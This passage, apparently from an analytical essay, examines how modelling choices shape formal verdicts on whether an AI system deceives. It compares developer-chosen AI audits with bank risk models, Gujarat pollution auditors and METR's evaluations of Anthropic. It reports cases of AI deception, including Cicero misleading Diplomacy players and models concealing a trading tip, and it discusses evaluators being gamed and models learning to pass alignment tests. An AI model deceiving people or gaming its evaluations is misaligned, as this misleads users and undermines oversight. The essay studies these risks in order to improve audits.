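One of the paper's case studies is Cicero, a system that Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Meta trained its dialogue model on a truthful subset of game data and added a filter that rejected messages disclosing its hostile plans. Starace and colleagues accept that deception was not the design goal, but they classify Cicero as deceptive because of what it caused other players to accept, and they call this classification unambiguous. The answer seems less clear by their own design-level standard, because an evaluator could conclude from the training data that Cicero was designed for honesty, or from the filter that it was designed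 for concealment.

### What counts as changed behaviour

The behavioural version of the test depends on whether the system changes its policy, so the auditor has to decide what counts as a change. In their trials on GPT-4, Ward and colleagues (2024) treated any difference in the output's meaning as a change, and noted that a language model's responses can depend on a prompt in subtle ways.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that interrupted an agent's written reasoning at 240 points in a grid task, added one sentence and made the agent choose a move. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the agent's preferred move in 9.6% of cases. If that rate held in a test of intent, an auditor who counted every change would find intent about one time in ten, even when the added sentence didn't guarantee any outcome. Each test therefore needs a baseline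 in which the auditor adds an irrelevant sentence of similar length and form.

The auditor also has to decide whether to measure the system's outputs or its preferences. A language model's preferences are the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. A sampling rule then selects one word, often after discarding the unlikely ones. In one experiment, Shkolnikov asked Gemma and Qwen factual questions about a record they could see. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In the rest, the models could not have given the false answer, whatever its probability. Where it was possible, they gave it about one time in five, often when the true answer had a higher probability. A developer who measures outputs under a strict sampling rule can therefore report no change in behaviour when the model's preferences have changed, and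 a critic can present a false answer selected by chance as the model's choice.

The wording of the question can matter as much. In the trading scenario, Shkolnikov varied whether Alpha's manager already knew about the tip. When she did not know, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 59 points stronger with a positively phrased question and 8 points stronger with a negatively phrased one. For Qwen, the differences were 25 points and 1 point. An auditor with a threshold of 5 points would find that Qwen responds to what the manager knows only when the question is phrased positively. Shkolnikov warns against quoting the averages, 33 and 13, without stating the phrasing.

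No experiment can determine how much a system's behaviour must change for the change to count, and this threshold affects the three conditions for deception differently. A low threshold makes it easier to find that the system changed its behaviour once the outcome was certain, and so to find intent. A high threshold makes it easier to find that the system's behaviour does not respond to the truth, and so that it does not believe what it told the target. A critic who used a low threshold for intent and a high one for belief could conclude that a system was deceptive when it had made an honest mistake. The auditor should at least use the same threshold throughout.

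The GPT-4 translation trial, which can be read in two ways, involved several of these choices at once. The added sentence that led GPT-4 to refuse was meant to guarantee only the user's knowledge, but it also named the product. On the first reading that Ward and colleagues offer, GPT-4 had not connected the text with the product until then. If so, it was in Louis's position, and the observers' model differed from GPT-4's.

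Two further prompts would have narrowed the dispute. One would name the product without claiming that the user knew how to make it. If GPT-4 refused, that would show that the name was enough to change its behaviour, so the original refusal would be no evidence that it had meant to teach him. The other would ask GPT-4 what the instructions were for before the product was mentioned. A correct answer would be evidence that it had understood their purpose, though the question itself might have prompted it to make the connection.

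## How far a motivated modeller can push a verdict

An auditor can settle some modelling choices by experiment, but a modeller with a stake in the verdict can make the rest in whichever way suits them. Computer scientists have studied how adding variables to a model changes a verdict about causation, and economists have studied how far someone can mislead an audience with a model while reporting all the data truthfully.

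### Adding variables can reverse a verdict on causation

Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, asks whether a modeller can reverse a verdict on causation without changing anything the model already gets right. He starts with an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock reaches it first. In the simplest model, *ST* and *BT* represent whether Suzy and Billy throw, *BS* represents whether the bottle shatters, and the only equation is *BS* = *ST* or *BT*.

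Halpern uses a definition of cause that he developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Under this definition, Billy's throw is a cause if we can set the other variables so that the bottle shatters when he throws and survives when he doesn't. In the simple model, it is enough to suppose that Suzy did not throw, so Billy's throw counts as a cause, and so does Suzy's.

As a safeguard, the definition also requires that if Billy throws and Suzy does not, the bottle still shatters even when other variables are set back to their actual values. The simple model has no variable that would make this fail, so Halpern adds two. *SH* records whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and *BH* whether Billy's rock hits it while it is intact. The equations become *SH* = *ST*, *BH* = *BT* and not *SH*, and *BS* = *SH* or *BH*. If Suzy does not throw and *BH* is set back to its actual value of 0, Billy's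 rock does not hit and the bottle survives, even though he throws. His throw is therefore no longer a cause, while Suzy's still is.

Halpern calls the larger model a conservative extension of the smaller one. It adds variables, but the old ones respond to each other exactly as before, whatever values we set them to. This requirement rules out crude cheating, such as making Billy's throw a cause again by adding a second route from his throw to the bottle. With that route, the bottle would shatter even if neither rock hit it, which contradicts the earlier model.

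Halpern proves that verdicts need not stabilize as a model becomes more detailed in this way. His construction is abstract, but a story from elsewhere in the paper can illustrate it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, nobody poisons it, and the drinker survives. In a model with only the antidote and the survival, the antidote is not a cause of survival, because the drinker survives with or without it.

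The modeller can now add a variable for an assassin who could have used poison but didn't. If he had, survival would have depended on the antidote, so the antidote becomes a cause. Next, the modeller can add a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison. In fact it neutralised none, and if that is held fixed while the assassin uses poison, the drinker dies, so the safeguard fails and the antidote is no longer a cause. Adding a second assassin makes it a cause again, adding a second neutralisation variable reverses that, and the modeller can continue indefinitely. Every step is a conservative extension. Halpern shows that a modeller can do the same with any two events that both happened and do not depend on each other.

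Halpern and Hitchcock suggested judging models by their stability. If the verdict stops changing as variables are added, that is a strong reason to accept the model, but a lawyer should be able to object if it keeps changing.

The alternation depends on far-fetched suppositions, since each new "yes" needs another imaginary assassin. Halpern therefore uses a normality ordering, which ranks possible situations by how typical they are. A supposition counts only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as what actually happened. He assumes that a situation fails this standard whenever an added variable departs from the value its equation gives it. Under this assumption, no conservative extension can make a single event a cause of an outcome if it was not one already. If the new variables follow their equations, the larger model behaves just like the smaller one. To change the verdict, the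 modeller would have to suppose that a new variable departs from its equation, as when the assassin uses poison after all, and the ordering excludes this.

So under this assumption, adding detail can acquit, as it acquitted Billy, but it cannot convict.

Halpern accepts that the assumption is strong. In effect, it treats the actual state of every added variable as normal, and a critic can avoid it when the circumstances were unusual. Suppose a chatbot makes a false claim about a product and the user buys it, but he would have bought it anyway because a friend happened to recommend it that morning. In a model with only the claim and the purchase, the claim is not a cause. If the critic adds a variable for the recommendation, he can suppose that there was none. The ordering allows this because a day without the recommendation is more normal, and the claim becomes a cause. The developer could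 respond by adding a variable for what actually persuaded the user.

The result also applies only to single events. A pair of events can change from not being a cause to being one, but only if one of the two was previously a cause by itself. This could matter when several AI systems are accused of jointly misleading someone.

The result also does not apply to a modeller who replaces variables instead of adding them. Halpern retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, using two pollsters, Alice and David, who each report a different voter's preference. If the modeller replaces Alice's report with a variable for whether the two reports agree, David's report becomes a cause of what is recorded for Alice's voter, even though David had nothing to do with that voter. Halpern accepts that this is silly as a description of that poll, but he thinks it would be right if someone had learned only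 that the two voters agreed.

### Adding variables has the opposite effect on intent

Ward and colleagues proved that a system intends an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the system's own model. A developer might therefore hope to clear a system of intent by adding variables until its decision stops being a cause, as Halpern did for Billy.

This doesn't work, because a finding of intent doesn't rely on the verdicts that Halpern's extra variables overturn. Billy's throw counted as a cause only if we supposed, falsely, that Suzy did not throw. The intention test makes no suppositions of that kind, because it guarantees outcomes only at the values that the system's actual choice would give them.

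The definition of intention implies the opposite asymmetry. A finding of intent rests on a smallest sufficient set of guaranteed outcomes. A conservative extension does not change what happens when the modeller guarantees any of the old variables, so if the payoffs, probabilities and reference set also stay the same, that set still passes the test and its smaller subsets still fail. New variables can create further sets that pass, so adding detail can produce a finding of intent but cannot remove one. This result requires no assumption about normality.

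In the war game, for example, adding a separate variable for the signaller's reward for defending turned an acquittal into a conviction. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the bystander intended the death only in the model without a variable for the hit. This is not a counterexample, because adding that variable is not a conservative extension. The death itself stops the trolley in the smaller model but not in the larger one.

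A developer who wants an acquittal therefore has to start with a coarse model or change something other than the number of variables. In the war game, the developer got an acquittal by adding a truce to the alternatives, which left the reward for defending as a sufficient reason to defend.

The critic can reverse this by splitting the reward into separate variables, say a medal and a promotion worth 0.75 each. The truce already prevents an attack, so guaranteeing "no attack" adds nothing to the truce's value.

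| Guaranteed outcome | Honest | Truce |
|---|---|---|
| Medal | 4.225 | 3.70 |
| No attack | 4.35 | 2.95 |
| Medal and no attack | 4.425 | 3.70 |
| Medal and promotion | 4.30 | 4.45 |

The medal and "no attack" are sufficient together, because honesty is then worth 4.425, more than the 4.40 from always defending. Neither is sufficient alone. The signaller therefore intended to prevent the attack after all, and the developer cannot undo this result by adding more variables.

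Suppose the reference set contains one alternative that is worse than what the system did, and the payoffs are additive. If guaranteeing an outcome would make the alternative even slightly more attractive, a critic can always make that outcome count as intended by splitting the system's other benefits finely enough. The critic guarantees these small benefits one at a time until the alternative falls just short of the actual choice. Guaranteeing the outcome as well then makes up the difference.

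This has limits. With additive payoffs, an outcome that the system is indifferent to, or would rather avoid, remains a side effect however finely the critic splits the rest. So the critic still has to show that the target's decision was worth something to the system. The added variables must also belong to the system's own model of the world, so the critic needs some evidence that the system distinguishes the medal from the promotion. Halpern points out that anyone who adds a variable commits to being able to intervene on it. An auditor can therefore ask what it would mean to award the medal without the promotion, and whether the system responds differently to that.

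### Producing a correlation that does not exist

So far we have assumed that the model's equations are correct, but in practice someone has to estimate them. *Cheating with Models* (Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss, 2021) calculates how large a false correlation an analyst can produce by choosing a model, without altering any data.

*Cheating with (Recursive) Models*, a 2019 working paper, gives the example of a pharmaceutical company that wants to show that a new drug improves ten-year survival. The company can't wait ten years, so it picks a biomarker, measures how the dose correlates with it, and looks up how the biomarker correlates with survival in older data. If the drug affects survival only through the biomarker, the correlation between dose and survival is the product of these two correlations. But the company may have chosen a biomarker that doesn't meet this condition.

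If dose and survival are in fact uncorrelated, the squares of the two measured correlations cannot add up to more than 1. Their product is therefore largest when both are about 0.71, which gives a false correlation of 0.5. Longer chains can do worse. For a model with *n* variables and a true correlation of *r*, the maximum is

(cos(arccos(*r*) / (*n* − 1)))^(*n* − 1)

The formula requires the model to have the correct mean and variance for each variable, which even a lay audience might check. It gives the following values.

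| Variables in the model | Maximum if the true correlation is 0 | Maximum if the true correlation is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A model with only three variables can make a moderately negative correlation look positive. As the number of variables grows, the maximum estimated correlation approaches 1, whatever the true correlation is.

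An analyst can reach these worst cases only if suitable variables exist, but in a large dataset they often do. Eliaz and colleagues took pairs of nearly uncorrelated variables from World Health Organization data and searched for the intermediate variable that produced the largest false correlation. With ten candidates the false correlation was still modest, but with hundreds it approached 0.5. For example, routing the link between urban population and liver cancer deaths through coal consumption produced a correlation of 0.43 and a plausible story about pollution.

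The bound concerns correlations, so it does not directly limit or predict verdicts of deception. It becomes relevant when someone estimates part of a causal model from separate datasets. For example, a critic might want to show that a chatbot's flattery keeps users subscribed a year later, but not yet have a year of data. He could multiply the correlation between flattery and trust by the correlation between trust and renewal, and choose the measure of trust that gives the largest product. An auditor who can measure the link between flattery and renewal directly does not need this estimate and can check it against the direct measurement.

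### Persuading an audience with true data

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, studied an audience that already has the data. A persuader offers a model of how the data came about, and the audience accepts it if it makes the data look more likely than their current explanation does.

Suppose a chatbot gave three false answers in twenty conversations. A model in which each answer has a 15% chance of being false assigns that exact sequence a probability of about 1 in 4,700. A model in which the chatbot was bound to get exactly those three questions wrong assigns it a probability of 1. The second model fits perfectly but gives no information about whether the chatbot is deceptive.

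Competition between persuaders doesn't solve the problem. In *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), persuaders who take turns under these assumptions can each offer a model that fits the data slightly better than the previous one, so whoever speaks last has the advantage. The process stops when someone offers a model in which the data were certain to occur whatever the truth, which leaves the audience with the beliefs it started with. If persuaders can also introduce new evidence, the audience may keep changing its mind indefinitely.

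Burkovskaya and Starkov's own theory assumes a more demanding audience. Their main example is a student deciding whether to take an MBA. In the example, the degree has no effect on earnings, and the two are correlated only because ability and social skills increase both. Work experience also increases earnings but is unrelated to having an MBA. The student accepts a causal claim only if every model that fits the data on the variables he knows about supports it. The correlation between MBAs and earnings does not convince him, because high earners might be more likely to take the degree.

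The business school then tells the student about work experience. In the data, experience and MBAs are uncorrelated overall but correlated among people with the same earnings. If high earnings led people to take MBAs, experience would be correlated with MBAs overall, because experience increases earnings. The only model of these three variables that fits the data is one in which the degree and experience both increase earnings. The student accepts this model and so reaches a false conclusion, even though all the data are true.

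His employer, who would have to pay for the degree, tries to correct him. She points out that ability affects both whether people get an MBA and how much they earn. But social skills also affect both, so MBAs and earnings are still correlated among people of equal ability, and the student still believes that the degree raises earnings. He gives up the belief only when she has disclosed both common causes. In general, Burkovskaya and Starkov show that disclosing one or two well-chosen variables can persuade someone that a link exists, if suitable variables exist. Dispelling a false link requires disclosing enough variables to account for the whole correlation, which means every common cause when many operate separately.

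If higher earnings really did lead people to take MBAs, the school could not convince this student of the reverse, whichever variables it told him about. The first speaker also has the advantage here, whereas under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's assumptions the last one does. Suppose the employer had started by telling him about a scholarship lottery, which affects who gets an MBA but not what they earn. By the same reasoning as before, he would have concluded that high earnings lead to MBAs. That is also false, but the school could no longer use work experience to persuade him, because no model of the four variables he would then know about fits the data.

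A similar dispute could arise over a chatbot's sales record. Keen customers may ask questions that prompt flattering answers, and they may also buy more. A critic could point to discount vouchers, which increase purchases and are unrelated to flattery, and conclude that flattery increases purchases too. The developer would then have to identify keenness and every other common cause of flattery and purchases.

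This asymmetry is compatible with Halpern's, in which adding detail can turn a conviction into an acquittal but not the reverse, because the two concern different questions. Halpern asks which events caused an outcome in a single episode, when everyone accepts the equations. The student does not know the equations and is trying to infer from correlations whether a link exists. A new variable can change his mind about how the old ones are related, whereas a conservative extension by definition leaves those relations unchanged. He also treats any unexplained correlation as evidence of a link, so the burden of proof falls on whoever denies the link.

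The MBA result is only suggestive for deception verdicts. It assumes nobody can run experiments, but an auditor with access to a chatbot can randomly assign flattering and neutral answers and compare purchases. It also assumes the student never suspects a hidden variable. Burkovskaya and Starkov note that if he did, hearing about both work experience and the lottery would show him that something else must affect both MBAs and earnings. The result applies best to outsiders who have only a developer's logs, with the variables the developer chose to release.

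### How people choose between causal accounts

These theories all make assumptions about the audience, and experiments give some idea of how realistic those assumptions are. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024), in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, showed people two or three causal diagrams, each presented as an explanation of the same data. Each diagram came with a recommended action, which cost money, and a promised payoff. Participants could look up correlations that were in principle enough to rule out the wrong diagrams, and the true model determined what they earned.

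Close to 40% of the students consistently chose the correct diagram, but only 5% of a sample of the US public did. Another 15% of students and 20% of the public used simple correlations correctly but not correlations that held a third variable fixed, the kind the student in the MBA example relies on. The remaining 45% of students and 75% of the public did not use the data effectively. One version of the experiment increased how often members of the public looked at the charts by 13 percentage points, but the share who chose correctly stayed at 5%.

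About 15% of student participants and over 40% of those from the public followed the diagram that promised the most, while 30% of students and 40% of the public chose the cheapest action. Among students, 23% favoured more complex diagrams and 10% favoured simpler ones. A modeller who adds variables to get a verdict may therefore also make the model more convincing.

Burkovskaya and Starkov cite a later version of this study as evidence that people are remarkably good at discarding models that don't fit the data. The 2024 figures support that claim for a minority of students and hardly at all for the public.

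The participants were choosing investments, whereas someone judging a deception case has no promised payoff to follow, so the percentages do not apply directly to juries or review boards. Experts would probably do better, since participants with graduate degrees or more knowledge of causal inference chose correctly more often. Higher stakes may not help much. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026), a survey of research on causal reasoning, reports that biases in judgement persist when experimenters raise the stakes by orders of magnitude, though they sometimes weaken slightly.

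## What happens when the party being judged chooses or pays for the model

Few members of the public in those experiments could use the data to rule out a wrong causal diagram, so a verdict may depend heavily on who draws the diagram. Most of the people who have run the formal tests for AI deception are the researchers who proposed them, so there is little record of how a developer or an accuser behaves when it supplies the model. The evidence comes instead by analogy from banks, factories and makers of scoring software, which have supplied or paid for their own assessments for much longer.

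### Who gains from which verdict

The table lists the main parties to a dispute over deception, the verdict each would usually prefer, and the modelling choices a reviewer might check first. The entries are inferences from each party's position and do not show how often anyone chooses a model to get the verdict they prefer.

| Party | Preferred verdict | What pulls the other way | What to check first |
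|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Not deceptive | A fault in an old model makes the new one look better | Whether the reference set includes an honest answer, and whether separate rewards have separate variables |
| Auditor whom the developer pays | Not deceptive, or a fault that is easy to fix | A scandal after a clean report | Which outcomes the auditor never tried guaranteeing |
| Evaluator who wins notice by finding faults | Deceptive | Losing access to the next model | Finely split rewards and a low threshold for changed behaviour |
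| Competitor | Deceptive, but only for conduct peculiar to the rival | Someone may apply the same test to its own product | The definition of deception |
| Plaintiff | Deceptive | Having to defend the model in court | Whether the system itself distinguishes the variables |
| Regulator | Whichever will survive an appeal | Blame for missing a real deception | Coarse variables that are cheap to measure |

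Competitors sometimes want an acquittal too, since a reference set that contains only one another's flattering chatbots would help to clear them all.

The choice of model can also favour one side without anyone intending it. In Microsoft's audit of conversational deception, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each came out ahead when it was the judge, so either developer would have gained by using its own model as the judge.

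### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that shareholders absorb losses first. Plosser and Santos, in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, describe how the international rules changed. Basel I sorted loans into broad groups and gave each group a fixed risk weight. Basel II let banks use their own models, so a loan's weight depended on the bank's estimates of how likely the borrower was to default, how much the borrower would owe at default, and how much of that the bank would lose. A bank that reports a lower chance of default needs less capital for the same loan, so it has a financial reason to prefer a model that makes its borrowers look safe.

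*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual loans to study Germany's introduction of this approach. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain underreported more. In an earlier version of the study, actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank put a borrower's chance of default at 1%, a gap of that size would make the true chance 1.5% to 2%.

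The link between the gap and the banks' gains matters more here than the size of the gap. Forecasting defaults is hard, and an honest mistake could make every bank too optimistic, but it is less clear why such mistakes would be larger at the banks that profited most from them. Large banks also benefited at the expense of small ones. Large AI developers could gain a similar advantage over small ones, since they can afford to try more causal models before submitting one.

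A second group of studies compares banks with each other. In a loan syndicate, several banks lend jointly to one borrower, so they all estimate the same borrower's chance of default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that within a syndicate, the banks with less capital, which most need low capital requirements, reported lower risk. The pattern held after they adjusted for each bank's general optimism or pessimism, and it was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans. The low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest that borrowers paid, which suggests that they contained less information about the borrower.

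Banks can disagree about a borrower in good faith. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues used confidential reports to the US Federal Reserve to link disagreement within loan syndicates to differences in credit models and private information, as well as to incentives. A gap between two banks' estimates is therefore weak evidence against either bank. Plosser and Santos have a stronger case because the estimates vary with how much the bank needs a low estimate, which a difference in modelling style would not obviously explain.

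### Factories that hire their own auditors

The banking studies show what happens when the judged party builds the model itself. AI developers may instead hire someone else to build it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the best evidence on that arrangement, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

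Since 1996, the state's High Court has required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The court's rules were meant to prevent collusion. An auditor could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, needed a new certificate every two years, and could lose it for a false report.

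In practice, the audits had little credibility. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for one, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have been taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them, but it lost the case.

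Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for a randomly chosen half, approximately, of the 473 eligible plants in two regions. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited such plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

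The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for suspended particulates, a form of air pollution, while back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
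| Plants under the new arrangement | 39% | 14% |

Some of this was probably laziness. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one. An auditor of an AI system could similarly accept the developer's causal model without running the interventions that might contradict it.

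Across all pollutants, auditors who worked for the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more honestly when the factory wasn't its client. Over the two years, the plants with more accurate audits also reduced their emissions, and the dirtiest plants reduced them most.

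The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show which change produced the results. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change works only with the others. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with back-checks. If nobody checks the audits, an auditor can take both the central fund's money and a bribe. Evidence from outside the randomised comparison suggests that paying for accuracy also helped on its own.

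### Choosing a measure that gives the right answer

Unlike pollution, deception has no legal limit or agreed method of measurement. Disputes over whether an algorithm treats groups fairly are a closer comparison in this respect. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how someone can get the finding they want by choosing which groups to compare or which measure of fairness to report.

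One example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, black people were more likely than white people to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that any given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows how both statements can be true.

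| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 50 | 25 |
| Share of high scorers who reoffend | 60% | 60% |
| Share of low scorers who reoffend | 20% | 20% |
| People who do not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| Share of those people who had a high score | 33% | 14% |

The scores treat the groups alike by Northpointe's measure, since a high score means a 60% chance of reoffending in either group, but they treat group A worse by ProPublica's. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a score like this cannot satisfy both measures. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either organisation of picking its measure dishonestly, but the dispute shows how a dishonest party could get a favourable verdict through its choice of measure, without misreporting any data.

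Meding and Hagendorff describe two ways to get a favourable verdict on an algorithm's fairness. One is to keep the same measure and search through groups. They simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no characteristics and an algorithm that was equally accurate for all of them, and by chance it still looked biased on some characteristics. The standard statistical remedy is to demand stronger evidence the more comparisons someone makes. Meding and Hagendorff applied this correction to a model that predicts how much medical care people use, with 134 characteristics to test. All three measures they examined showed a significant difference by race before the correction, but only one did afterwards.

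The correction could also help a company hide a real bias. The company would only need to test many irrelevant characteristics and then apply the stricter standard to the one that matters. An auditor should therefore ask why each comparison was included, as well as how many there are.

The other way is to keep the group the same and search through measures. On the medical data, 8 of 12 measures pointed to bias against black people and 4 to bias against white people. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made an algorithm far more accurate for one group than the other, and 3 of the 12 measures still showed no bias. More data would not help, because the measures quantify different things. Meding and Hagendorff consider countermeasures to this kind of selection to be at an early stage.

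Both kinds of selection can occur in a test of intent. An auditor who tries fifty added sentences and reports the one that changed the system's behaviour is searching through comparisons, so the statistical correction applies. A developer might instead search through measures, by trying five reference sets and reporting the one that yields an acquittal. All five may describe the episode accurately, so no correction can determine which to use.

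### What anyone can check afterwards

Behn and colleagues could measure the banks' optimism because borrowers eventually defaulted or repaid. The colleges in Gujarat could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. Usually no later event confirms a verdict of deception. If an auditor finds that an assistant intended to mislead a user, nothing that later happens to the user will show whether the auditor was right.

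A second laboratory could repeat a random sample of the auditor's interventions, as the colleges did with pollution readings, and this should be cheaper with a language model than with a factory. The laboratory would need access to the same version of the model under the same settings, and enough runs to account for random variation in its answers. These back-checks would expose invented or careless results, but not a convenient choice of variables, because the second laboratory would be repeating interventions the auditor chose.

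The syndicate studies suggest a way to detect bias in that choice. Plosser and Santos compared ratings of the same loan by banks with different stakes in it, so they did not need to know which borrowers defaulted. An oversight body could similarly give the same episodes to several modellers, some working for the developer and some not. If the developer's modellers acquitted more often than the others, and especially if the gap widened when the developer had more to lose, that would be evidence of bias even if nobody knew the correct verdicts.

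The method shows only how modellers lean relative to each other. If all of them depend on developers for work or access, they may agree because they share a bias. The method also needs many episodes that several modellers have judged, and formal tests of deception are still too rare to provide them.

The analogies may exaggerate the problem, because banks and factories gained money or avoided penalties from favourable numbers, whereas few developers currently gain or lose much from a formal verdict on a causal game. They may also understate it, because banks at least had to estimate a defined quantity and Gujarat's auditors followed a standard procedure. Regulators later limited how far banks' own models could lower their capital requirements, and nobody has set a comparable limit for models of deception.

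### Who admits and pays the evaluators of AI

In 2026, an outside evaluator generally needs the developer's cooperation to examine anything the developer has not released. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR says these companies have also given it access and tokens, the units they use to measure model usage.

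METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example of the access evaluators can get, and on what terms. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and gives no verdict on deception. According to a news report, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

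METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but the estimate depended heavily on the method. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index of model performance, and 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR had no fee at stake but still had to choose a model of the data, and an evaluator with a motive could have chosen one that showed hardly any change or one that showed progress nearly three times as fast.

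Readers cannot fully check how METR made that choice. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was also free to state its main conclusions about risk.

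These terms would work less well for a formal test of deception. Readers cannot interpret the test's verdict without the variables, the reference set and the outcomes the auditor guaranteed. A developer could reasonably withhold the details of its training rewards, but if it also withheld the list of variables, the public would not know what the verdict was about.

Access to a company's private reports can reveal differences between what it publishes and what it believes. In August 2026, Anthropic stated in the public version of a report that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as the commentator Markus Brinsa describes it in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.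 METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A single honest estimate can fall just below a stated limit, so one such figure does not by itself show manipulation. The evidence against the pollution auditors in Gujarat was that hundreds of their readings clustered just below the limit, while readings from back-checks did not.

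METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic while depending on it for access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey on how people used the model. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published either criticism.

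*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), by the critic SE Gyges, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and close social connections with the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

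METR takes no fee, which removes one of the incentives that corrupted the pollution audits in the Gujarat experiment. But the developer still decides which evaluators to admit, so evaluators have a reason to act in ways that get them invited back. METR's published disagreements are the strongest answer to Gyges, but they cannot show what an evaluator with guaranteed access would have written.

### Proposals for more independent audits

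Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading developer give embedded outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to doing this immediately. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had received equipment and workspace at Anthropic, and that the company could still require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

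Gyges points out that the comparison with bank supervisors is imperfect, because METR lacks the authority over Anthropic that a government regulator has over a bank. Legal compulsion would address that, and in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) the writer Zvi Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. He would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no report.

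In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of auditing is premature. She says that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught a model to do well on alignment tests. On her account, changing who pays the auditor would not be enough, because an independent auditor would still have to rely on private judgement. Formal tests of deception also rely on private judgement as long as each auditor can choose the variables.

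Legislators are requiring audits of AI developers before the methods are settled. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that Illinois had become the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Gujarat also required audits of factories by law, limited how long an auditor could serve and penalised false reports. Its audits were still unreliable until someone other than the factory chose and paid the auditor, and other people repeated the auditor's measurements. If developers choose and pay their auditors under the Illinois law, the number of audits completed will be little evidence of their accuracy.

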